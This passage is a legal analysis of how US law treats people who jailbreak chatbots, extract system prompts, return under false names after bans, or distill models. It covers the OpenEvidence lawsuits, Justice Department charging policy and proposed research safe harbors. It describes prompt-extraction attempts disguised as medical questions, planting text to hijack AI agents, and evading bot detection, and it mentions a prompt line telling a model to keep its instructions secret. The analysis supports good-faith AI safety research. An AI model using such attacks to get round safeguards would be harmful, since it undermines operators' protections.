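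The copyright owner's authority matters under Section 1201 when a test produces work that the AI company doesn't own. If a chatbot's filter blocks newspaper articles, the company would have to show that the newspaper had authorised the filter. It could hardly use the section against a newspaper for extracting its own articles, since the newspaper is the copyright owner.

### Applying the rulings to filters, system prompts and bans

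A safety filter, like SearchGuard, blocks requests whether or not the user cooperates. The *Reddit* ruling also weakens part of the Register's reasoning. She thought it significant that so many prompts pass a filter. On changing IP addresses, she relied on a case in which blocks were ineffective because the defendant could still reach the site by other routes. The *Reddit* judge, however, accepted that a measure can control access even though it leaves the same content open to other people.

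But SearchGuard protects pages that already exist, while in Case 1, where a researcher gets a chatbot to give forbidden content, the model writes the answer after the prompt arrives. The company would therefore have trouble naming a copyrighted work that its filter protected. It could name its own software, but a forbidden answer gives a customer no more access to that software than a permitted one does. The DVD and Blu-ray bodies made this argument when they opposed the exemption. A Section 1201 claim thus looks weak in Case 1, unless the jailbreak makes the model reproduce an existing work such as a song lyric.

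As under the CFAA, the company has a stronger position in Case 2, because a system prompt is an existing text and may well be copyrighted. In *Reddit*, the judge rejected the argument that passages of a few sentences are automatically too short for copyright, and many system prompts are longer than that. OpenEvidence's lawsuits against its competitors include DMCA claims.

In Case 2, it is harder to say whether anything controls access to the prompt. Often the only protections are a line of text telling the model to keep its instructions secret and the model's training to follow such lines. The researcher can compare that line to robots.txt, which also works only if the software reading it complies. The company would reply that robots.txt asks outsiders to stay away, whereas this line instructs the company's own model to refuse them. That is a good reply, but it does not bring the line within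 the statutory definition. Unlike a CAPTCHA, which lets in anyone who completes it, the model has no password or test that unlocks the prompt. The Register's position is therefore stronger than NTIA's, though the point is not settled. If a court sided with NTIA, a researcher who published a program designed mainly to extract system prompts could also violate the ban on tools.

Copyright law is more lenient than hacking law in Case 5, where a banned researcher returns under a false name. The company's login system is an access control, but the researcher logs in with credentials the company has just issued. Courts have repeatedly held that this sort of deception is not circumvention, even though the earlier ban might make the same login unauthorised under the CFAA. A notice telling the researcher not to come back is more like a posted rule than an access control.

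How the researcher returns could change this. A researcher who fills in the sign-up form by hand and completes its CAPTCHA has done what the system requires of a human visitor. But running thousands of automated tests through rotating addresses, with software that imitates a human user, is similar to what Reddit accused SerpApi of doing. The Register's tolerant view of address rotation came before that ruling and rested on very little evidence, so relying on it for a product with bot detection would be unwise.

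### The next round of exemptions

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will need a full review. The security research exemption should therefore continue from October 2027 to October 2030.

It is less clear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption for AI research. The Office sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes in a notice of October 28, 2026. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, mentions six of them: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, two classes for video games and one for repair. None of those concerns AI research, but one of the other four might.

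The first comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due a month later. The deadline for new petitions was August 24, 2026, so if AI research is not among the ten classes, supporters will have to wait for the following round. In 2024, supporters had no concrete example of a researcher who had abandoned a test because of Section 1201, and the Register invited them to come back with evidence that the section itself was impeding their work.

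## Terms of service, trade secrets and false identities

Opponents of the 2024 exemption called companies' terms of service the real obstacle to AI research. These terms are a private contract, so a company can sue over a breach even if the tester has broken no hacking or copyright law. The company may add a trade secret claim if the test reveals something confidential, and may allege fraud if the tester gave a false name.

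OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, has brought most of these claims. In 2025 it sued three competitors, Pathway Medical, Doximity and Veracity Health, for allegedly probing its product. None of them was an independent researcher, but what they allegedly did has a lot in common with Cases 2 and 5.

### Fifteen minutes on OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed against Pathway in Massachusetts federal court in February, describes a product with two levels of access. Members of the public could ask two questions a week. Healthcare professionals got unlimited use of a stronger version if they registered with a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers.

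The complaint alleges that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered from Montreal in September 2024 using the number of a medical professional in Florida. On November 9, he allegedly entered dozens of prompts meant to obtain the system prompt, many of them worded to look like questions about drugs or illnesses. He also typed "Haha pwned!!", gaming slang for a humiliating defeat, which OpenEvidence cited as evidence of malice. Companies can keep logs of prompts, so jokes that other researchers type while testing could be cited in the same way.

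In December, OpenEvidence's lawyers sent Pathway a letter demanding that it stop. Pathway offered a "voluntary pause", but OpenEvidence says Pathway tried to get in again after receiving the letter. OpenEvidence then sued for misappropriation of trade secrets, breach of contract, violations of the CFAA and Section 1201, and unfair competition under Massachusetts law. Besides damages, it wanted Pathway to destroy any product derived from OpenEvidence's secrets and to hand over source code for inspection.

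Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a much smaller incident. According to Pathway, the main allegations concerned one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. Pathway said Mullie had used his real name and email address and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American number to give. It also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a physician to open an account on Pathway's product.

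The two versions conflict less than they seem to. Mullie could have registered under his own name with somebody else's number, and he could have sent dozens of prompts in 15 minutes without learning anything.

### What the terms forbid

OpenEvidence's terms forbade users to impersonate anyone or to "circumvent any protective technological measure associated with the Services". They also prohibited searching its content with scripts, bots and other automated tools.

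The large AI companies have used similar clauses. OpenAI's terms of December 2024, for example, prohibited users from bypassing its safety measures, reverse engineering its services, extracting data automatically or using its output to develop competing models. Ordinary business software can also come with a ban on building competing products. In a dispute over a platform for managing property debt, the US District Court for the District of Delaware quoted a contract that barred a customer from using the platform "to build a competitive or substitute product or service".

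A ban on bypassing safeguards covers Case 1, and probably Case 2 if the company has trained its model to keep the system prompt hidden. A ban on automated extraction is a problem for anyone measuring how often a filter fails, because a reliable measurement may take thousands of requests. As worded, these clauses apply equally to researchers and thieves. Good faith is not a defense to a claim that a researcher broke the terms, unless the company has promised not to enforce them against researchers.

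### When the terms bind

A contract needs agreement, so courts generally ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms and did something to accept them, such as ticking a box. They are much less willing to enforce "browsewrap" terms, which sit behind a link and supposedly bind anyone who uses the site.

Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's terms were browsewrap because unregistered visitors never had to accept them. That may be true of those visitors, but Mullie had registered, and OpenEvidence alleged that he accepted the terms by signing up. A tester with a paid chatbot account will seldom have a better argument than Mullie's. Someone who tests a free version without logging in has a stronger argument, and someone who plants text on a web page and never visits the AI company's site, as could happen in Case 4, has a stronger one still.

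### What a company can recover

Under Massachusetts law, a company suing for breach of contract also has to show that the breach harmed it. Pathway said that an inaccurate registration and a conversation that yielded nothing harmed nobody. OpenEvidence could point to the cost of investigating and blocking the accounts, which it put at well over $5,000. Pathway disputed that this spending counted under the CFAA, though contract law doesn't share that statute's focus on technological harm.

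Damage to a company's reputation could be far more expensive. But if customers leave because a researcher has accurately reported a flaw, the loss is mainly due to the flaw. A US court considered a similar problem in *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999). Reporters had used false job applications to get work in the supermarket chain's stores, where they secretly filmed how employees handled food. The Fourth Circuit refused to let Food Lion recover for the effects of the broadcast without meeting the First Amendment standard for defamation. It also threw out the fraud verdict because Food Lion had not shown that relying on the reporters' lies had injured it. Food Lion was left with two dollars in damages, for trespass and disloyalty to an employer.

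This offers researchers limited reassurance. *Food Lion* binds only the federal courts in a few eastern states, and the case took years. A company can also ask for an injunction, like the one LinkedIn obtained against hiQ, and a researcher who keeps testing despite the order risks being held in contempt.

### Whether a ban on testing is enforceable

Courts have enforced comparable restrictions. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), the Federal Circuit upheld a software licence's ban on reverse engineering, even though copyright law might have permitted it as fair use. By that reasoning, a customer can give up by contract a freedom that the law would otherwise provide.

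The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews, performance assessments or similar analyses of what they bought. A report that a chatbot's weapons filter fails is arguably a performance assessment. But the act doesn't give customers a right to test a product in ways the terms forbid, and it still lets companies prohibit the disclosure of trade secrets.

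A researcher could also argue that a ban on testing violates public policy. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce contracts on that ground, but the researcher would need to identify the policy that the ban violates. The Justice Department's guidance on good-faith research is some evidence that the government values such work. But the guidance concerns only criminal charges, and a judge could reasonably reply that Congress has never given outsiders a right to test someone else's service. A complete ban on testing therefore seems enforceable in most cases, though a company may recover little money by enforcing it.

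### Whether a system prompt can be a trade secret

A trade secret claim may be more valuable. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people don't know it and it isn't "readily ascertainable" by proper means. Misappropriation is acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using a secret that somebody obtained that way.

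The act defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying the product.

OpenEvidence compared legitimate benchmarking to buying a rival's soda and tasting it, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises to steal the recipe. But trade secret law allows more than tasting. The buyer may also analyze the soda in a laboratory to work out the recipe. Prompting a chatbot for its instructions falls somewhere between laboratory analysis and burglary, because the tester uses only the access a customer has but obtains the instructions themselves instead of working them out from the product.

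Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) mostly doubted that asking for a system prompt is improper in itself. James Grimmelmann of Cornell called it "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". Agatha Liu, a lawyer in private practice, thought it "not a good thing, but it's not terribly illegal". Fabio Marino, another practitioner, said a person with legitimate access who merely asked the right questions could argue that this was not misappropriation.

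Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University was less sure. He recalled a 1970 case, *DuPont v. Christopher*, in which an appeals court found that photographing a construction site from the air might be improper. Aerial photography was then an expensive way to learn a competitor's layout, but now anyone can look at satellite images. Goldman expects the same kind of arms race over AI, and thinks a court will eventually hold that some model-maker did enough to protect its secret even though a clever person could get around the defences. Researchers' skill at getting around defences, which makes their findings interesting, would then count against them.

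Trade secret protection also depends on how easily users can get the system prompt from the product. OpenEvidence said that only a handful of its employees could see its prompt and that it had trained its model not to reveal it. Such precautions are of little use if the chatbot will recite the prompt to any customer who asks, because the prompt is then readily ascertainable. A company cannot fix this with its terms of service. Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers told Bloomberg Law that if an AI product is public and its workings are easy to ascertain, "slapping 'no reverse engineering'" on it shouldn't create a trade secret.

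At the other extreme, a prompt that emerges only after thousands of specially constructed attempts has a much better claim to be secret. Most real prompts probably fall in between. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, note that courts typically give hidden architecture far more protection than anything a user can see. A system prompt is hidden until the product displays it, and the Pathway case ended before a court could decide whether to treat it as hidden or visible.

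Companies also face a problem of proof. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had obtained all or part of its system prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use when they suspect something but can't yet prove it. Pathway replied that the statute doesn't prohibit a failed attempt. A transcript of the chatbot reciting the prompt would have proved acquisition, but it would also have given Pathway evidence that the prompt was easy to obtain.

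Pathway's reply was right about damages, but it left out that the act also lets courts issue injunctions against *threatened* misappropriation. That may explain why OpenEvidence kept alleging that Pathway had "acquired or threatened to acquire" its secrets. A separate criminal statute also covers attempts, but it requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and either an intent to injure the owner or knowledge that the theft will do so. Few academic testers would meet those conditions.

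Pathway also objected that OpenEvidence had never shown the court its system prompt, even under seal, and had described it only in phrases such as "crown jewel" and "brain". This objection might have delayed the case rather than defeated it, because OpenEvidence could presumably have amended its complaint to describe the prompt more specifically. The law firm Finnegan reports that another judge of the same court, in *Gratuity Solutions v. Toast*, allowed a claim over software configurations to proceed because the plaintiff had described them specifically enough. OpenEvidence would still have had to show that its prompt was valuable, and Grimmelmann described such prompts as "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model".

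### The hacking and copyright claims

OpenEvidence alleged under the CFAA that Mullie had used somebody else's number to get into the full version, and had then tried to get past the restrictions inside it. Pathway answered that the website was open to the public, as LinkedIn's profiles were in *hiQ*, and that Mullie had obtained nothing.

Neither answer is entirely convincing. The public could ask only two questions a week, too few to account for dozens of prompts, although Pathway maintained that the content was available without any login. "Information" under the CFAA doesn't have to be proprietary, so ordinary medical answers from the restricted version might qualify. Pathway had a stronger argument about damage, because OpenEvidence had cited the offence of intentionally damaging a computer without alleging that anything had slowed down, crashed or changed.

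For its Section 1201 claim, OpenEvidence counted the registration check, its passwords and the model's built-in refusals as access controls. Pathway relied on the Register's 2024 finding that adversarial prompting isn't circumvention, and on a Massachusetts decision that entering a valid username and password without permission isn't either. It also argued that a control doesn't count if it leaves another route to the same material open, and that Mullie hadn't bypassed any controls.

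### How the lawsuits ended

In August 2025, Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors, announced it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity, so in October it dropped the Pathway case without prejudice, meaning it could sue again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case. The judge never ruled on Pathway's arguments.

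OpenEvidence had sued Doximity and two of its executives in June, again bringing trade secret, CFAA and DMCA claims. It alleged that Doximity's AI director had posed as a gastroenterologist and told OpenEvidence's chatbot to repeat its rules, according to Legal.io's *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. Doximity responded in September with its own claims of false advertising and defamation, and accused OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

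The case changed considerably that October. Doximity's 2026 annual report to investors says that OpenEvidence added Pathway as a defendant and dropped its trade secret claim. The amended complaint had four claims, and Section 1201 was not among them:

- violation of the CFAA
- breach of contract
- unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else
- trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's movable property, such as a server

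On January 22, 2026, the judge dismissed the trespass claim and let the other three proceed. This was the closest any of the lawsuits came to a ruling on the merits, though the judge was still assuming that OpenEvidence's factual allegations were true. The surviving CFAA claim also involved alleged impersonation, so the decision doesn't establish that a prompt alone can be unauthorised access. It does show that a company can get a case like this past the first challenge, after which both sides usually have to produce documents and witnesses. An individual researcher might have to settle at that point, even with a strong defence.

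The unjust enrichment claim fared better than a similar one in New York. When Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's Section 1201 claim over robots.txt, he also dismissed its claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reports that he found federal copyright law displaced the unjust enrichment claim. An AI company that complains only about copying may face the same objection, so it has a reason to focus its case on how the tester gained access.

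Doximity and OpenEvidence settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*), ending the last of the three cases.

OpenEvidence sued Veracity Health, maker of the rival product Vera Health, in the federal court for northern California. The most detailed account of the allegations is *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health* by iatroX, another company that sells clinical AI. It says OpenEvidence alleged more than 600 attempts to get in by impersonating healthcare professionals, followed by the extraction of training-related material for a competing product. The claims included misappropriation of trade secrets and tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting someone else's contracts or business relationships). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence told the court on October 31, 2025,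 that the parties had settled. They did not make the terms public.

### Copying a model through its answers

Veracity allegedly took material from a rival's chatbot to build its own. On a larger scale, developers can do this by distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that a distiller needs only ordinary programmatic access. The distiller sends many carefully constructed queries, records the answers and trains a "student" model on them, without breaking into a server or stealing the original model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted).

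The law firm illustrates the incentive by comparing the reported cost of developing ChatGPT-5, more than $2 billion, with that of DeepSeek's R1, about $6 million. OpenAI alleges that R1 came partly from distilling ChatGPT. The comparison exaggerates the saving because the $6 million covers only the additional computing for training. R1 also can't have been a copy of GPT-5, which came out months later.

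A trade secret claim against someone who distills a company's model, by training another model on its answers, is difficult because the company meant its customers to see those answers. It can hardly call each one a secret, so it would have to argue that thousands of them together reveal something that no single answer does, such as how the model reasons. A contract claim is simpler if the company's terms forbid customers from training competing models.

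A researcher measuring how often a filter fails may look much like a distiller in the company's logs, since both send thousands of systematic queries by program. They use the answers differently. A researcher who keeps only what the measurement needs, and trains nothing on it, has a good reply to an accusation of copying but a weak one to a clause that forbids automated extraction for any purpose.

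### False names and borrowed credentials

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, by Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the risk that pretending to be someone else could also break anti-fraud laws. Computer scientists have learned to work around the CFAA, the DMCA and terms of service, but those precautions don't address this risk. The paper finds possible fraud problems in many common methods, including fake accounts, audits of AI systems and attacks on AI models, because these can involve a false identity or false information.

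Federal wire fraud is the most serious risk in theory. It means using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception, and it carries up to 20 years in prison. Paying the full subscription price, so that the company loses nothing, may not protect a researcher. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a person who obtains money or property through a material lie can be guilty even without meaning to cause a financial loss.

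Two requirements still protect most researchers. The deception has to be aimed at money or property, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's answers are property in this sense. The lie also has to be material, meaning it could have affected the company's decision. A company that accepts any name and never checks would have trouble showing that a pseudonym on a new account mattered.

Using a real person's details is much riskier than inventing a name. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie used the number of a real person in Florida, who had no part in the conflict between the two companies. Federal law adds a mandatory two years in prison for knowingly using another person's identity while committing certain felonies, including wire fraud and felony CFAA offences, but that penalty doesn't apply to an invented name.

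### Cases 2 and 5

In Case 2, where a researcher with an ordinary account gets a product to reveal its system prompt, the company's easiest claim is breach of contract. The researcher accepted the terms and probably broke them, but the company would struggle to prove much harm. A trade secret claim could be worth more but is weaker, because the researcher didn't lie to anyone and can describe the test as reverse engineering. A court would probably accept that description if a few plain questions were enough to reveal the prompt, but might not if the researcher needed weeks of automated attempts.

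A researcher who sends the text only to the company leaves the secret intact, but publishing it in full destroys any remaining secrecy and gives the company a real loss to claim. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the system prompt for a lender's chatbot contained instructions to mislead applicants, the researcher could take it to a regulator. The act has no similar protection for reporting an ordinary security flaw to the public.

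The researcher in Case 5, who returns under a false name after a ban, is in a much weaker position. They have accepted the terms a second time while lying about who they are, and the company can claim the cost of finding and blocking the new account. It is also easier to argue that the false name was material, since the company would have refused the real one. *Food Lion* would still help against a private fraud claim if the company could not show that relying on the lie injured it.

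The risk is greatest if the banned researcher uses the new account to extract the system prompt. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so the company could argue that the false name made everything the researcher obtained through the account improperly acquired. The reverse engineering defence, which works fairly well in Case 2, might then fail even if the researcher typed the same questions.

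## Promises not to prosecute or sue in the United States

A researcher who may have broken the CFAA or a company's terms is safe in practice if nobody enforces them. Some prosecutors and companies have promised in advance not to enforce them. How much such a promise protects researchers depends on what testing it covers and how easily its makers can withdraw it.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

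The Justice Department adopted its current policy on CFAA charges in May 2022, replacing one from 2014. The full text is in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the department's manual for federal prosecutors. The policy's best-known instruction is to decline cases against people doing good-faith security research. But it also limits what prosecutors may treat as unauthorised access, whoever the defendant is, and those limits may matter more to people who test chatbots.

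To charge someone with exceeding authorised access, a prosecutor has to establish five things:

1. Code or configuration, and not merely a contract, divides the computer into areas such as files, folders, user accounts or databases.
2. The defendant had permission to use some areas but was "unconditionally prohibited" from using others.
3. The defendant entered a prohibited area.
4. The defendant knew the facts that made this unauthorised.
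5. Prosecution would serve the department's goals of promoting privacy and cybersecurity.

In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether a contract could put part of a computer off limits. The Justice Department has mostly decided that it can't. It makes an exception for agreements that bar a person from particular files or accounts in all circumstances, but not for the terms of a web service that lets the public register without human approval. Most chatbots let people register this way, so a prosecutor who follows the department's charging policy can't charge a customer merely for breaking a usage policy.

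Under the policy, a prosecutor can use even a weak barrier as evidence that a defendant knew they had no permission, provided the technology was "intended (however unsuccessfully)" to keep people out. A tester therefore gains little by arguing that a filter was easy to beat. But the prosecutor still has to identify a prohibited area, and a safety filter doesn't obviously create one.

The instruction about research is one of eight factors that prosecutors weigh when deciding whether a case serves the department's goals. Under it, prosecutors "should" decline a case of good-faith research, which is slightly softer than the statement that the department "will not" bring charges if the conditions on access are not met. Another factor could count against AI testers, because prosecutors may see more need for deterrence when someone uses a "novel or sophisticated technique", which describes many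 jailbreaks worth publishing.

The policy's conditions on access don't apply to the offence of intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a command. A customer with a valid account can commit that offence, so a tester who crashes a chatbot may have to rely on the research factor alone.

The department has also made it harder for a local prosecutor to bring a weak case alone. If the department's computer-crime section recommends against charging someone with exceeding authorised access, the prosecutor needs approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to go ahead.

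### What researchers can't get from the policy

Nobody can enforce the policy in court, because it ends with a statement that it creates no right or benefit for anyone in litigation with the United States. A defence lawyer can cite it to try to talk a prosecutor out of a case, but can't have charges dismissed on the grounds that the prosecutor ignored it. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that legal experts were still advising researchers to be cautious.

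In a May 2022 alert, the law firm WSGR noted that a later administration could reverse the policy on its own, since the Justice Department had not changed any statute or regulation. The department's manual still contains the May 2022 text. The firm also cited a case from 2000 in which the department charged someone who had found a flaw in an email system and reported it to the provider. Prosecutors dropped the charges only after the defendant appealed. The case seems inconsistent with Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco's statement, in the department's announcement of the policy, that it had "never been interested" in prosecuting such research.

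The policy doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors either. EFF complained in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022) that it did nothing about civil suits under the CFAA or about state anti-hacking laws, some of which are even broader. State laws matter to AI testers because California's, which covers many of the leading companies, defines access so broadly.

WSGR thought the policy might even make civil suits more likely, because telling prosecutors not to charge researchers implies that some research does violate the CFAA. A company could cite the policy in court to argue this. The Register of Copyrights had a similar worry about granting an unnecessary exemption. But a researcher could cite the same policy for its narrow reading of unauthorised access, which would help the researcher at least as much as the implication would help the company.

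### The department's 2024 plans for AI flaws

The department's separate Vulnerability Disclosure Framework, from 2017, explains how organisations can set up a disclosure programme, meaning published rules on what outsiders may test and how they should report flaws. In a September 2024 speech, *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, Argentieri, who headed the Criminal Division, announced that the computer-crime section was revising the framework to cover AI systems and intellectual property law. She also invited researchers to raise concerns about criminal laws that might apply to good-faith AI red teaming.

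Argentieri's speech described good-faith research more broadly than the 2022 policy does. It included work on discrimination and inaccurate outputs, which the policy's definition probably doesn't cover. But prosecutors don't have to follow a speech, and a revised framework would still be advice to companies on what to permit.

HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, pressed the department to explain how the charging policy applies to AI. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). By January 2026, HackerOne had stopped waiting for further guidance and written a framework for companies to adopt.

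### Executive Order 14409

The next instruction to prosecutors came in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". It also covers people who use AI during such a break-in to further another crime.

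The order doesn't make anything illegal that was legal before. Section 4 applies only to access or damage that already breaks the law, so a jailbreak that wasn't a hacking offence in May 2026 didn't become one in June. The order doesn't mention good-faith research or withdraw the 2022 policy, so prosecutors are still instructed to decline such cases.

The order may still affect which cases prosecutors investigate. It targets people who use AI to break into computers, and someone who attacks a chatbot isn't obviously doing that. But a tester might use one model to generate attacks on another, and a researcher who plants text to take over a stranger's AI agent comes close to one of the order's examples, "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". That example involves later using the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose, which an honest researcher would not do. The order therefore changes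 little for a researcher who is plainly acting in good faith, but one whose conduct looks suspicious has more reason to worry, because the president has now instructed prosecutors to pursue AI-assisted hacking.

The order supports some testing through two measures, neither of which gives uninvited outsiders permission to test anything. It creates a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws. It also sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government and selected partners early access to their most capable models.

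### State laws on frontier AI

Disclose.io, a project that promotes standard legal promises to people who report flaws, examined ten state measures on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The measures generally require large developers to publish safety frameworks, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbor.

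Disclose.io thinks the laws could nevertheless make research harder. A developer with a legal duty to manage the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request about security, and little reason to ask whether the user has permission to run the test. These laws concern catastrophes. California and the states that followed its wording set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no ordinary test comes close to that. But Disclose.io argues that developers will still restrict any abilities that could in theory lead to such an attack.

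Disclose.io acknowledges that this is a prediction, and AI companies were already refusing hacking requests before the laws existed. The prediction mainly concerns people who use AI to test other systems, but the same caution could make a company quicker to suspend someone who keeps attacking its filters.

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 comes closest to recognising legitimate testing. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds the permission given, and that impairs the integrity or availability of data or systems. A test the owner has approved is therefore not a cyberattack, and a developer doesn't have to plan for it as one. Disclose.io recommends this definition to other states but notes that a developer may still treat an approved test as misuse.

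The Connecticut definition helps outsiders less if they test a chatbot without being asked, because the owner hasn't approved the test. They might do better relying on the requirement of impairment, because a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text leaves the system and its data intact.

### A legal and a technical safe harbor

No government policy can stop an AI company from suing a researcher or closing their account. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues therefore asked AI companies to offer a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical safe harbor against account closures, and drafted the wording for both.

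Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would give up claims under the DMCA for bypassing technical measures, waive any terms of service that forbid the research, and treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and similar state laws. If someone else took legal action against a researcher, the company would help make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

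A policy that calls research "authorized" could protect a researcher more than one that only promises not to sue, which would still let a prosecutor charge a possible crime. Most CFAA offences require unauthorised access, so a company that gives permission in advance removes something the prosecutor would have to prove. However, a company can't authorise content that is illegal to generate.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. They would not intentionally look at other people's data. If a flaw exposed such data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

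Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers would not gain protection by claiming to be researchers, because protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards. This test works well for lawsuits but less well for account bans, because a company has to decide whether to suspend someone while the suspicious activity is still going on.

The technical safe harbor is meant to address that problem. Universities or other independent organisations could approve researchers beforehand, give them access through traceable keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could keep suspending accounts but offer a transparent appeal, and restore the accounts of people found to be doing good-faith research. Advance approval prevents interruptions, though Longpre and colleagues concede that it would work badly if companies accepted only a few partners.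 An appeal is open to more people, but a suspension could still ruin an experiment that must test the same version of a model throughout.

Their survey of seven companies showed that in early 2024 the industry was far from adopting either proposal. They found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcing their usage policies. Some companies' terms were openly hostile to research on copying. Midjourney warned users that if their knowing infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You". The licence for Meta's Llama 2, a model that anyone could download, ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.

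Several companies already had safe harbors, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. According to Longpre and colleagues, Cohere permitted adversarial attacks on its API (its interface for other programs) without making an explicit legal promise. OpenAI read an early draft of their proposal and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although exactly what those phrases covered remained unclear.

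Longpre and colleagues objected most strongly to a clause in which Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. The objection is a good one, because a company embarrassed by a finding could decide, after reading it, that the researcher never qualified for protection. A company does need to make the first decision, since it can't wait for a judge before responding to what may be a real attack, but that doesn't justify making its decision final.

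The proposal came with an open letter to the companies. ARVA, which supported the letter, summarises its main points in *Safe Harbor Letter*: the public needs independent evaluation of powerful AI systems, company policies can discourage such evaluation, and companies should provide basic protections and fairer access. The letter had no legal force. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) took the issue to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complaining that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

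### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on January 20, 2026, turns much of this proposal into a standard text that its customers can adopt. The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects people who test an AI system for a flaw, a vulnerability or an "unintended outcome", so it covers jailbreaks without researchers having to argue that they expose a security flaw. Its definition of good-faith research also omits the word "solely", which appears in the government's definition, making it easier for people with mixed motives to qualify.

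A company that adopts the statement calls this research authorised and grants a limited exemption from terms of service that would interfere with it. The company promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical measures. If someone else takes legal action against the researchers, the company will confirm on request that they acted in good faith, as far as it has the information.

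The conditions on avoiding harm and on using the findings largely follow the government's definition. Researchers also have to report the research to the company while its programme is active. HackerOne says research may not qualify if, for example, the researcher demands payment before handing over findings, takes sensitive data, or copies a system to build a competing product.

Research on bias may still fall outside the framework. If a hiring assistant ranked men higher, an employer would probably regard that as an unintended outcome. But researchers have to use their findings primarily for the security or safety of the system or "those who use" it, and rejected applicants don't use the assistant. A company that wants such studies would be wise to say so.

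HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, adds that a company shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith or withdraw protection afterwards. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common standards and best practices. This answers the complaint about sole discretion in principle, but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle the disagreement. The guide also says that adopting the safe harbor doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so a company could display the badge without listing its most important model.

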